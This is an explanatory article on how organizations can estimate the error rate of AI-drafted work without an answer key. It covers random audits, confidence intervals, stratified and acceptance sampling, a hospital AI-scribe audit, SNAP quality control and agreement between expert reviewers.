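# How ordinary organizations can check AI output quality without ground truth

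## What does it mean to check AI output without ground truth?

When organizations use AI to draft letters, summarize meetings, write code and prepare reports, somebody has to decide whether the result is fit to use. Ground truth is the correct answer for a case, known independently of the AI and of whoever is checking it, like the answer key to a multiple-choice test. Office work rarely comes with ground truth, so organizations use a reference standard instead, meaning whatever they rely on to mark an output right or wrong. This is usually the judgment of an experienced employee.

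The people with this problem mostly work for deployers, organizations that use an AI system without having built the model. A town council or a small law office seldom has machine-learning staff, but it has the outputs, its own files, employees who know the work, and customers who sometimes write back.

Suppose a firm uses AI to draft 2,000 customer letters a month, and 5% of them, or 100 letters, contain a consequential error, such as a wrong refund amount or a deadline that isn't in the customer's contract. The firm doesn't know the error rate, because all the letters are fluent and the bad ones read much like the others. An error here is anything that would make the task's owner, the manager answerable for the letters, send the draft back, so a clumsy sentence does not count.

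### Four ways for the truth to be missing

Sometimes the truth exists but takes time to look up. For example, a reviewer can check whether a cited source exists or whether a figure matches the company filing it came from. Hom (2026), in *AI Output*, a column for internal auditors, recalls that a few well-known accounting firms published AI-invented material. In some cases the cited sources did not exist and the human reviewers had not noticed. Anyone could have found this out by trying to open the sources, as Hom, a vice president at the insurer MetLife, does with every source an AI supplies. The obstacle is the time these checks take. If checking one letter against the customer's file takes ten minutes, checking 2,000 letters a month takes 333 hours, roughly the working time of two full-time employees.

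In other work, the correct answer becomes known only later. A lender that uses AI to assess loan applications learns only after months or years whether a borrower repays. Even then, a single default does not show that the assessment was wrong. If the AI gave each of 100 loans a 5% risk of default and five borrowers defaulted, its ratings were about right. Outcomes like these can show whether a batch of predictions was accurate, but rarely whether a single prediction was. By the time the outcomes are known, the lender may have switched to another model.

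For some decisions, an organization never learns whether the AI was right. A company that screens job applicants with AI can see how the people it hires perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have performed. The screening tool may therefore look excellent to the company even if it rejects many capable people. Lenders have the same problem, since a refused loan has no repayment record.

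Sometimes experts disagree about the correct answer. Two experienced teachers can give the same essay different grades without either having misread it. Looking harder or waiting won't settle the disagreement, so the school has to choose whose judgement to use as the reference standard, or how wide a range of grades to accept.

One customer letter can involve all four. The refund amount is in the billing system. The firm will know in a few weeks whether the customer complains, but it will never learn whether a better letter would have kept a customer who left. Two managers may disagree about whether the apology is warm enough. A reviewer who gives only an overall impression of the letter treats the refund amount as a matter of taste, even though they could check it in the billing system in a minute.

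### Catching errors and measuring them

People check AI output to catch individual errors before the output is used, or to measure how often the AI makes errors, and they often confuse these two purposes. Measuring the error rate helps managers decide whether to give the AI more or less work, or whether a new model is an improvement. Devine (2026), in *Checking AI's Answers Isn't the Same as Testing It*, makes this distinction for accounting firms and tells them to build a test before they hand a task to AI.

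A check can be good for finding errors but bad for measuring how common they are. Suppose a supervisor at the letter firm reads the 200 letters that promise a refund, because mistakes there cost money, and finds all 40 errors in them. The supervisor has efficiently caught 40% of the month's 100 errors by reading 10% of the letters. But dividing those 40 errors by the 200 letters read gives an error rate of 20%, four times the true rate of 5%, while dividing them by all 2,000 letters gives 2%, less than half the true rate. This is a targeted review, which covers letters where errors seem likely and so cannot by itself show how common errors are overall.

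If the supervisor instead picks the 200 letters at random, about ten will contain an error, allowing for chance variation. Ten in 200 is 5%, which is close to the AI's true error rate. But about 90 other letters with errors will have gone out to customers. This method is a random audit, a close review of outputs chosen by chance. A firm that relies on it alone will have a good estimate of its error rate but will correct very few of the errors.

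Most practical advice is about catching errors, not measuring how often they occur. Hom gives low-stakes internal work a quick check and reviews by hand anything that goes to a stakeholder or feeds a key decision. This is a sensible way to allocate effort, but it doesn't produce an error rate. Dynamic Business' *A simple checklist for catching AI slop before it reaches your customers* comes closer to measurement because it recommends keeping a record of what reviewers catch. Such a record shows which kinds of mistake recur, but not how many mistakes there were, because it leaves out the ones reviewers missed.

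### The basic rates

Three numbers describe how well a check works. Suppose a reviewer at the firm reads all 2,000 letters and flags some as wrong, with this result:

| | Wrong letters | Correct letters | All letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 190 | 250 |
| Passed | 40 | 1,710 | 1,750 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

The error rate describes the AI and is the share of all outputs that contain an error (100 of 2,000, or 5%). The other two rates describe the reviewer. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags (60 of 100, or 60%). Medical statisticians call this sensitivity, and machine-learning researchers call it recall. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags (190 of 1,900, or 10%). Neither is very informative without the other, because a reviewer who flagged every output would have a catch rate of 100% without separating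 wrong outputs from correct ones.

The 40 wrong letters that the reviewer passed are escaped errors, which are errors still present when the firm sends the output. They make up 2.3% of the 1,750 passed letters, compared with 5% of all the letters before review, so the review has roughly halved the risk to a customer who receives a passed letter. But only 60 of the 250 flagged letters, or 24%, are wrong. The other 190 are false alarms, even though the reviewer flagged only a tenth of the correct letters, because there are nineteen times as many correct letters as wrong ones.

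Without ground truth the firm cannot fill in this table. It sees 250 flags, and after a second look at each it has 60 confirmed errors. Those 60 are the product of three quantities:

confirmed errors = number of letters × error rate × catch rate

The AI actually makes errors in 5% of the 2,000 letters and the reviewer catches 60% of them, so the firm's log shows 60 errors. The log would also show 60 if the error rate were 3% and the reviewer caught every error, or if the error rate were 30% and the reviewer caught only 10%. In the last case, 540 of the 600 bad letters would have reached customers. Trends are also hard to interpret, because a drop to 30 confirmed errors next month could mean that the AI improved or that the reviewer stopped reading closely. To tell these explanations apart, the firm needs other information, such as a closer reading of randomly chosen letters or a test of the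 reviewer on errors the firm already knows about.

### Why a vendor's benchmark score does not settle the matter

Companies that sell AI models publish the models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an answer key. A score of 95% means an error rate of 5% on the benchmark's tasks, but not necessarily on other tasks.

The mix of work alone can change the measured error rate substantially. Suppose 1,600 of the firm's letters are routine and the AI gets 2% of them wrong, while 400 deal with complicated disputes and the AI gets 17% of those wrong. That makes 32 and 68 errors, or 100 in all, which gives the firm's 5% error rate. Even if run honestly, a benchmark made only of routine letters would show a 2% error rate for the same model, and one split evenly between the two types would show 9.5%.

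Checking AI output can also require local knowledge. Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *The Work AI Index 2026*, describe a financial analyst whose AI summary of last quarter's numbers does not match the source spreadsheet. They argue that connecting the AI to all the company's systems would not have been enough, because the model still could not have known which version was final, or that the finance department had restated the numbers two weeks earlier. In their survey, 53% of workers said critical information they need for their jobs is not accessible through their AI systems. Benchmark tasks, by contrast, normally come with the material needed to solve them.

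The firm and the benchmark's designers may also define errors differently. A letter can state every fact correctly and still promise something the firm does not offer. A benchmark also scores a model in one set-up, while the firm's results depend on its own instructions, templates and files. Hom adds that a model's performance can get better or worse over time. Benchmark scores can help the firm decide which models to try, but it then has to check its own letters.

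### What organizations report doing

Surveys from late 2026 suggest that a fair amount of AI output goes out unchecked. The polling company YouGov questioned more than 1,000 Australian professionals, and 200 senior decision-makers at organizations with at least 20 employees that actively use generative AI. Dynamic Business reported in November that 27% of the professionals and 28% of the decision-makers said their organization shares AI-generated work with customers and internal stakeholders without checking it first. Figma, which sells design software, paid for the study. It is unclear from the reported wording how often this happens, and the figures don't separate work sent to customers, such as a quote, from internal work, such as a memo to a colleague.

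Surveys that word the question differently get very different numbers. *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. The figure comes from a global study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, a consultancy that sells advice on AI. KPMG's *Trust in AI global insights 2025 Australia snapshot* (2025) words the item as "relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy", so a worker who had done this only once could truthfully answer yes. In a survey of over 1,000 employed US adults by Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, 35% said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it (CPA Practice Advisor, *AI Slop Survey*, 2026).

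By contrast, Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster* covers a survey of 1,000 UK business decision-makers for the AI company UnlikelyAI, in which 99% spent at least some time each week checking AI output. This conflicts with the Melbourne figure less than it seems to, because someone who checks some outputs and accepts others unchecked belongs in both groups.

Headline figures need the same care. Hinds and colleagues surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. Glean, which sells workplace AI, published the results. The headline figure, 69% of AI users, combines people who admit to passing on work they have not verified, do not fully understand or could not defend with people who used unapproved tools or blamed AI for their own mistakes. Only 12% said they knowingly deliver AI output they believe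 is wrong.

Some organizations also use AI to check AI output. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reports research by GWI, a seller of consumer-survey data, which found UK business leaders using one AI to fact-check another. Hom sometimes runs the same task through several AI tools and compares the answers. Agreement between the tools is less reassuring if they tend to make the same mistakes.

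In the GWI research, 56% of leaders had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Databox (2026), which sells analytics software, reports that 74% of business users have shipped a decision, report or other output based on a wrong AI number. Both figures are shares of people who have had at least one bad experience, so they are weak evidence of how often AI errs. Anyone who uses AI heavily enough will eventually have such an experience, even if errors are rare. If the letter firm's AI made an error in only one letter in a thousand, and the errors were independent, the firm would still send at least one bad letter in about 86% of months.

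These surveys hardly cover measurement. The closest figure comes from BSI, which sells standards and certification. In October 2025, it found that 32% of organizations had a process for logging problems or inaccuracies with AI tools, according to AI Data Analytics Network's *BSI warns of AI governance crisis*. Even those organizations would mostly log errors that somebody noticed.

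## What can a random sample of outputs show?

If a random audit finds 5 wrong letters out of 100, the firm's best estimate of its error rate is 5%. The arithmetic takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet, but choosing the letters at random and not reading too much into a sample of that size take more care.

### Running a random audit

Before anyone sees the sample, the firm writes down what counts as an error. For customer letters, "a wrong amount, date or name, or a promise of something the firm does not offer" would be enough. If the reviewer makes up the rule while checking, the error rate will partly reflect how strict they felt that day. The firm counts the letters with at least one error, so a letter with two wrong figures counts once.

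Next, the firm needs a complete list of the month's letters, which statisticians call a sampling frame. A letter that isn't on the list can't end up in the sample. If the firm takes the list from its mailing system, it will leave out the drafts that employees threw away as hopeless, and the AI will look better than it is. The firm also has to decide whether to audit the AI's drafts or the letters that were sent. An audit of drafts measures the AI alone, while an audit of sent letters also measures the employees' editing. To audit drafts, the firm has to save each one before anybody changes it.

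To draw the sample, someone can put a random number beside each letter in a spreadsheet, sort by that column and take the first 100. Or they can pick a random starting point between 1 and 20 and take every twentieth letter from there. *Sampling*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, recommends this kind of draw to the state agencies that audit payments in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food.

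The same regulation forbids the agency to replace a household once the draw has picked it. A reviewer at the letter firm will be tempted to replace a letter when the customer's file is missing or the case is long and tedious, but those letters may well be wrong more often than the rest. Suppose the reviewer can't settle 10 of the 100 letters and finds 5 errors among the other 90. The error rate in the full sample could be anything from 5% to 15%. Reporting 5 out of 90, or 5.6%, assumes that the unsettled letters are no worse than the others.

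The reviewer then checks each letter against the customer's file. At ten minutes a letter, 100 letters take about 17 hours. Reviewers miss some errors even when they read slowly, so the audit estimates how many errors a careful reader would find, which is usually fewer than the AI made.

### How precise is the result?

Another 100 letters from the same month might contain three errors or eight. A confidence interval shows how much chance could affect the estimated error rate. If the firm repeated the audit many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true error rate.

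One good method for error rates is the Wilson interval. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has the formula:

limits = [ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the error rate in the sample, n is the number of letters in it, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 5 errors in 100 letters, the top of the fraction is 0.0692 plus or minus 0.0468, and the bottom is 1.0384. The limits are therefore about 2.2% and 11.2%, or between 43 and 224 wrong letters a month for a firm that sends 2,000.

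With 20 errors in 400 letters, the estimate is still 5%, but the interval shrinks to between 3.3% and 7.6%. Checking four times as many letters roughly halves the width of the interval, and the same holds for larger samples. A firm that wants to halve the width again would need to check about 1,600 letters, most of the month's output.

Many people learned a simpler formula, p ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n ). It works badly when errors are few, which is when a firm most wants to rely on it. For one error in 100 letters, it gives an impossible lower limit of about minus 1%. For no errors, it gives an interval of zero width, wrongly implying certainty that the AI never fails. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. For very small samples or very few errors, NIST also describes an exact method. In its example, an inspector finds four defective items among 20, and the 90% interval runs from 7% to 40%.

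These formulas account only for chance. If the list of letters is incomplete or the reviewer is careless, the true rate can easily lie outside the interval.

### Why a percentage is the wrong target

The formula does not include the number of letters the firm sends. A random sample of 100 is almost as informative about 200,000 letters as about 2,000. The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* gives an example in which 5% of items are defective. The chance of finding no defects in a sample of 20 is 35.5% when the items come from a batch of 1,000 and 35.8% when the supply is unlimited.

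The size of the batch does matter when the sample is a large part of it. If the firm checks 400 of its 2,000 letters, only the other 1,600 remain uncertain, so the interval for that month narrows by about a tenth. This doesn't help if the firm wants to predict how the AI will do next month.

The SNAP rules follow the same logic. The minimum sample grows with a state's caseload until the caseload reaches 60,000 households a month, then stays at 2,400 cases a year. A state can sample 1,020 instead if it promises not to challenge its error rate because of the sample size.

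Many organizations nevertheless set a rule such as "review 10%", but the protection this gives depends on the size of the batch. Suppose that 4% of the items in a batch are defective and an inspector passes the batch if a 10% sample contains no defects. A batch of 50 passes 81% of the time, and a batch of 1,000 passes less than 2% of the time. According to *Statistical Quality Control*, such rules were once common in industry too, because people believed that a fixed percentage gave fixed protection.

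An organization can review a smaller percentage of its AI's outputs and still measure the error rate more precisely. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes an insurer whose AI raises output from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000, while the share that people review drops from 10% to 5%. The article treats this as a loss of oversight, which is right for catching errors, because the number of decisions nobody reviews rises from 900 to 4,750. But the sample also grows from 100 to 250, so if the insurer draws it at random, it can estimate its error rate more precisely than before.

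### When the audit finds no errors

If n randomly chosen outputs contain no errors, the error rate may still be above zero. Its upper 95% limit is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

The rule follows from the chance of a clean sample. If the error rate is p, each letter has a chance of 1 − p of being correct, so n letters are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of happening:

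(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. With 100 clean letters, the limit is 3%. The Wilson formula gives 3.7% for the same sample because it allows 2.5% for error on each side, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% on the upper side.

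Under a "review 10%" policy, a department with few outputs learns much less about its error rate than one with many. A department that produces 200 outputs reviews 20 of them, and if all 20 are fine, its error rate could still be as high as 15% (14% by the exact calculation). A department that produces 20,000 outputs reviews 2,000, and if all of those are fine, the upper limit falls to 0.15%.

Small samples often miss rare faults. Suppose that 1% of the firm's letters, or 20 a month, give the wrong cancellation period. The chance that 50 randomly chosen letters include none of them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The firm would have to read 299 letters for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If one such letter could lead to a lawsuit, the firm would do better to search all the letters for cancellation periods and compare each with the contract than to rely on a random audit.

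### Checking risky work more heavily

The firm usually has some idea of where errors are likely. Of its 2,000 letters, 1,600 are routine and 400 deal with complicated disputes. A simple random sample of 200 would contain only about 40 dispute letters, too few to learn much about them. The firm can instead use stratified sampling, which means splitting the list into the two groups, called strata, and drawing 100 letters at random from each.

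Suppose the reviewer finds 2 errors among the routine letters and 17 among the disputes. Adding them up gives 19 errors in 200 letters, or 9.5%, but this is far too high as an estimate for the whole month, because disputes make up half the sample and only a fifth of the letters. To correct for this, the firm weights each group's error rate by its share of all letters:

overall error rate = (0.8 × 2%) + (0.2 × 17%) = 1.6% + 3.4% = 5%

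To calculate the standard error, the firm multiplies the square of each group's weight by p(1 − p)/n, adds the results and takes the square root. The standard error is 1.35 percentage points, which gives an interval of roughly 2.4% to 7.6%. A simple random sample of 200 letters with ten errors would give about 2% to 8% by the same kind of calculation, so stratifying has improved the overall estimate only a little. It helps more with the disputes, where the firm now has 100 letters and a Wilson interval of 11% to 26%. With 7 errors in 40 disputes, the interval would have been 9% to 32%.

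Weighting works because every letter had a known chance of selection. In a targeted review, letters that don't look risky have no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for their absence. The resulting error rate is often too high, as it was for the supervisor who read only refund letters, but it can be too low if the AI's worst errors are in letters that everyone considers safe. It may also rise while the AI stays the same, because the supervisor gets better at spotting suspicious letters. Picking letters by the AI's stated confidence has the same drawback.

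A sample that deliberately includes many difficult answers can make checking software look much less accurate than it is on typical answers. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) tested software that flags unsupported claims in AI answers about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. For one type of prompt, 67% of the flags were right in a sample of this kind, compared with 96% (23 of 24) in a representative sample. The 96% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 24 flags (Wilson interval 80% to 99%), and another AI model judged which flags were right.

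The firm can correct the errors in its refund letters and still estimate the error rate for the whole month. It reads all 200 refund letters, where it finds 40 errors, and a random sample of 100 from the other 1,800. If 3 of those 100 are wrong, the firm estimates 54 errors among the 1,800 and 94 in all, an error rate of 4.7%. The interval is wide, about 2.9% to 9.6%, because the estimate for the 1,800 letters is based on only 100 of them.

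### Passing or failing a whole batch

Sometimes a manager needs to decide whether this week's letters can go out more than they need to know the error rate. Factories have long used acceptance sampling for decisions like this. An inspector draws a random sample from a batch, called a lot, and accepts the whole lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of defective items, called the acceptance number. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) is the current international standard, and it applies to administrative procedures as well as manufactured parts.

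A plan consists of a sample size, n, and an acceptance number, c. NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* describes two common ways to choose them. The inspector can look them up in published tables, or decide how often lots at each of two quality levels should pass and calculate the n and c that achieve this.

NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan with a sample of 52 and an acceptance number of 3. If the letter firm used it, a reviewer would read 52 of the week's letters and release the batch if no more than three were wrong. At an error rate of 5%, the chances of finding exactly zero, one, two and three errors are 6.9%, 19.0%, 25.5% and 22.4%. They add up to 74%, the chance that the batch passes. Repeating the calculation for other error rates gives the plan's operating characteristic curve, which shows how well the plan separates good batches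 from bad ones:

| True error rate in the batch | Chance of passing, up to 3 errors allowed | Chance of passing, no errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | 59% |
| 2% | 98% | 35% |
| 5% | 74% | 7% |
| 10% | 22% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

A stricter rule that allows no errors in the same 52 letters would stop 41% of batches in which only one letter in a hundred is wrong. Someone would then have to go through each of those batches by hand.

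Acceptance sampling is useful only if some batches are worse than others. *Statistical Quality Control* describes a factory whose output is always 4% defective on average, with an inspector who takes 5 items from each lot of 50 and rejects the lot if any is bad. The inspector rejects 18.5% of the lots, yet the accepted ones are still 3.6% defective. The improvement comes entirely from the five items found to be good, since the other 45 are still 4% defective on average. An AI that makes the same kinds of errors at the same rate every week is like this factory, and whether a batch passes is mostly luck. The plan is much more helpful if the AI suddenly starts using last year's price list and gets a fifth of the letters wrong, because such a batch would pass only about once in 250 times.

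### When an old sample no longer applies

An audit estimates the error rate only for the letters on the list. Using it to predict next month's rate assumes that nothing important has changed, which often isn't true with AI. If the firm switches to a new model or rewrites the prompt (the standing instructions the AI receives with every letter), the old result is weak evidence about the new drafts. Even a small change to the prompt can remove one kind of error and introduce another. Insurance Thought Leadership suggests more review after a change of model or data, a new product or use case, or a jump in complaints or in how often employees overrule the AI. Crayton similarly says that software that grades AI answers needs a new test whenever the prompts, models or raters change.

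A stratified sample makes it easier to adjust for a change in the mix of work. Suppose disputes grow from 20% to 40% of all letters, while the AI and its instructions stay the same. The firm can keep the old error rates, 17% for disputes and 2% for other letters, and change only the weights: (0.6 × 2%) + (0.4 × 17%) = 8%. It can't rely on the old rates after a change of model, because they may no longer be accurate.

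Small samples also give weak evidence of whether a new model is better. If the firm finds 5 errors in 100 letters before the change and 10 in 100 after it, the error rate seems to have doubled, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from a drop of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 12. With 20 errors in 400 letters before and 40 in 400 after, the interval would run from a rise of 1.4 points to one of 8.6, and the firm could be fairly confident that the new model is worse.

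Vendors sometimes update a model without the firm noticing, so auditing 25 letters every week is safer than auditing 1,300 once a year. If the firm records the date, model and prompt version for each letter, it can later leave out letters from an older set-up.

### An audit of AI-drafted clinic notes

UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California, audited an AI scribe, software that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the doctor's note. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer doctors used it to create 7,545 notes. The doctors assessed 356 of their own notes, or 4.7%, usually within hours of the visit, and took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the survey (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*).

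The survey asked about four kinds of error. An omission is something the AI left out that the doctor would have included. A hallucination is something the AI made up. An accidental inclusion is something someone said during the visit that the AI misreported or had no reason to include, such as a remark it credited to the wrong person. Bias is content that could lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable patients. The doctors rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 for negligible to 5 for serious and imminent.

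| Type of error | Notes affected, out of 356 | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

The 23 errors rated 4 or 5 occurred in 19 notes, or 5.3% of the sample. In one, the AI added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. In another, it wrote that a patient had diabetes when the patient did not. Less serious errors were much more common, and 114 notes, or 32%, had at least one error rated 1 or higher. The audit's error rate is therefore 5% or 32%, depending on what counts as an error.

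The Wilson interval for 19 notes in 356 is 3.4% to 8.2%. Across all 7,545 notes, that would be about 260 to 620 AI drafts with a potentially serious error. The doctors may have corrected many of these errors before signing.

The real uncertainty is larger than this interval shows, because the notes were not a random sample. The doctors were early adopters who had volunteered, and they may use the scribe more skilfully than their colleagues would. The hospital asked each of them to assess ten notes on each of two days, for a total of 620 assessments, but received only 57% of these despite sending reminders. Nobody knows whether the missing notes were better or worse than the ones assessed. Busy doctors might have skipped the survey on days when the notes needed a lot of correction, or they might have filled it in only when something was wrong.

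Heavy users also had too little influence on the result. One doctor created 809 notes and another 10, yet the typical doctor assessed about 11. To estimate the error rate for all 7,545 notes, the hospital would have to weight each doctor's results by the number of notes that doctor created, as the letter firm does with its routine letters and disputes.

Notes by the same doctor also tend to resemble each other, so 12 notes from one doctor are less informative than 12 notes from 12 doctors. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples*, published by Statistics Canada, accounts for this by using a smaller "effective" sample size in the Wilson formula. If we guess that the correlation between notes by the same doctor is 0.1, the 356 notes would be about as informative as 170 independent ones. The interval would then be about 2.8% to 9.8%, without adjusting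 for volunteers or missing surveys.

The vendor also gave the hospital figures on how much the doctors edited the drafts, but technical problems limited these to 960 notes. The median note had 9% of its words changed, and the averages for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The doctors left 143 notes (15%) exactly as the AI had written them.

Edit data are a poor substitute for an audit, though they are easy to collect and Taylor and colleagues plan to use them for long-term monitoring. The ear, nose and throat doctors found no errors in the 26 notes they assessed, yet the median edit in the 21 of their notes with data was 34%, about four times the figure for family doctors. Presumably they were changing the style or adding detail. A doctor can also rewrite a third of a note and still miss a wrong dose.

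### How US food assistance audits itself

State agencies that run SNAP have audited random samples of their own decisions for decades. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger advocacy group, traces the system back to the Food Stamp Act of 1977. Each month the agencies draw a random sample of households receiving benefits and recalculate what each one should have received. The states review about 50,000 cases a year, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees the program, reviews about half of them again (USDA, *SNAP Quality Control*). USDA uses both sets of results to calculate each state's error rate. The national rate is an average of the state rates, weighted by each state's share of benefits, so it is a stratified estimate.

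The official national error rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in wrong payments (USDA, 2026), down from 10.93% the year before (USDA, 2025). These rates are shares of money, not of households, and they add overpayments and underpayments together instead of letting them cancel out. They also don't measure fraud, since most of the errors are honest mistakes by caseworkers or applicants.

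The reviews are far more thorough than anything the letter firm would do. The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that each case takes about 8.4 hours of state staff time, including 3 hours to go through the file and 3.5 hours for a field investigation. With record-keeping and the households' own time, the total for 46,418 cases is 414,216 hours a year. USDA's *Supporting Statement* for an earlier version of the review form, which used 2021 wages for state staff, put the annual cost at about $7.2 million for the states and $12.8 million for the federal government, or roughly $440 a case combined.

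Even so, the audit produced no national error rate for fiscal years 2015 and 2016. After doubts arose about the states' figures, USDA examined all 53 state agencies during those years and could confirm that the data were sound in only 11. According to the Federal Register's *Provisions To Improve the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program's Quality Control System* (2023), more than half the states had committees that discussed errors and found ways to reduce them before sending in the results. Some states marked cases as incomplete to keep errors out of the count. Between 2017 and 2021, eight states settled with the Justice Department over allegations that they had biased their reviews.

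The problem lay with the people who judged the sampled cases, not with the random draw. They worked for state agencies that gained from finding fewer errors, because states with low error rates could earn bonuses. Congress abolished the bonuses in 2018, and USDA says it has regained confidence in the data. But a 2025 law gives states a new financial reason to find fewer errors, because those with error rates of 6% or more will have to pay between 5% and 15% of benefit costs, in most cases from October 2027. A company can create a similar conflict of interest by asking the manager who bought an AI system to audit the letters it writes.

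The new penalties have also led to interest in using AI to find payment errors before the money goes out. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated this with records from the random audits. Under the study's main assumptions, choosing cases by statistical risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with AI flags. However, no AI system read any case files. The simulation assumed that AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents and that 80% of its flags would be right. Its figures also aren't comparable with the official error rates, because the public records leave out households that were ineligible for any benefits, which generally lowers the starting rates by a few percentage points.

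The simulation does show that random audits can also help decide which cases to check later. Its risk scores came from a model trained on cases that auditors had drawn at random and checked in earlier years. The letter firm could do something similar without a model. It could look through a year of audited letters to see which types have errors most often, then have a supervisor read more letters of those types before they go out.

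## How far can expert judgement stand in for the truth?

A firm can draw a perfectly random sample of letters and still get the wrong error rate if the person judging them makes mistakes. Most organizations rely on an expert spot-check, in which an experienced employee reads some of the AI's outputs and marks each right or wrong. This measures how often the AI agrees with the expert, which equals how often the AI is right only if the expert is always right.

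Suppose the letter firm's expert recognizes 80 of the month's 100 wrong letters but misremembers a rule and also rejects 57 of the 1,900 correct ones (3%). If the expert read every letter, the firm would record 137 errors, an error rate of 6.9% instead of 5%. A new AI that made no errors would still seem to get 3% of its letters wrong, while an AI that had picked up the expert's mistakes would look better than it was.

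### Five AI tools in a hospital

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes how the radiology department of a large US hospital decided whether to adopt five AI tools. The researchers followed 23 managers, most of whom also worked as radiologists, for 11 months in 2019 and observed 31 meetings. One tool outlined brain tumors on scans, one estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, and one sorted chest X-rays by urgency. The other two looked for breast cancer, one on mammograms and one on ultrasound images.

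All five tools had high reported accuracy. Developers usually reported a score called AUC, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The bone-age tool scored 0.989 and the mammogram tool 0.93, which was 0.11 higher than radiologists. None of the tools met expectations when the hospital ran its own pilot studies, in which its own radiologists supplied most of the answers used to check them. One manager called the tumor tool's segmentation "atrocious" and said it included half the scalp.

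Looking for an explanation, the managers began to doubt the answer keys, including their own. For the tumor pilot, they had used outlines drawn by one senior specialist. When they projected one on a screen, they realized each of them would have drawn it differently. For bone age, they had averaged two radiologists' estimates and had no outside way to check either one. "Is the radiologist right? We don't know!" said one manager.

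*The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, an article for managers by Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023), describes a breast-cancer tool that made headlines by outperforming every expert in a test. According to the article, the answer key came from a panel of radiologists who looked at a single mammogram for each case, the same image the tool received. Radiologists normally also compare earlier images, order an ultrasound, examine the patient and consider her age and family history. The best test of their diagnosis is a biopsy, together with the patient's health in later years. If the answer key is a panel's majority verdict, a tool can beat every panel member by matching the majority more often than any of them does, without finding more cancers.

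The 2021 paper describes a different answer key for the hospital's mammogram tool: biopsies performed within 120 days of the mammogram. If so, the key was much better than the article suggests, and the test's main weakness was that the radiologists compared with the tool could not see earlier images. Either way, the test did not show that the tool would beat radiologists doing their normal job.

The hospital still took three tools further. The chest tool's mistakes mattered less because it only changed the order in which radiologists read the X-rays, and the existing methods for tumors and bone age were themselves unreliable. The managers could not say whether the two breast-cancer tools were worth their risks. Lebovitz and colleagues add that, after discovering the problem with the mammogram test, the managers decided to develop a new tool with a better answer key.

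They advise buyers to ask a vendor where its answer key came from, then compare this with how the buyer's own experts would verify such a decision. If a vendor tells the letter firm that experts approved 98% of its AI's letters, the firm should ask whether those experts had the customers' files. Without the files, they could judge the tone of a letter but not the refund amount.

### Do the experts agree with each other?

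When an organization can't check its experts against anything better, it can at least find out whether they agree. Suppose two reviewers at the letter firm separately read the same 100 letters:

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| First reviewer passes | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 92 letters, which sounds reassuring. But two people who each flagged six letters at random would also agree on most of them, because both would pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed method for testing AI in companies, gives the formula:

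κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of letters the reviewers agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance. By chance, both would pass a letter 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.4% of the time and both would flag it 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.4% of the time, so pₑ is 0.887. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

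The same raw agreement can produce a much higher kappa when errors are common. If each reviewer flagged half the letters, and they agreed on 46 bad ones and 46 good ones, raw agreement would still be 92%, but chance agreement would be only 50%, so kappa would be 0.84.

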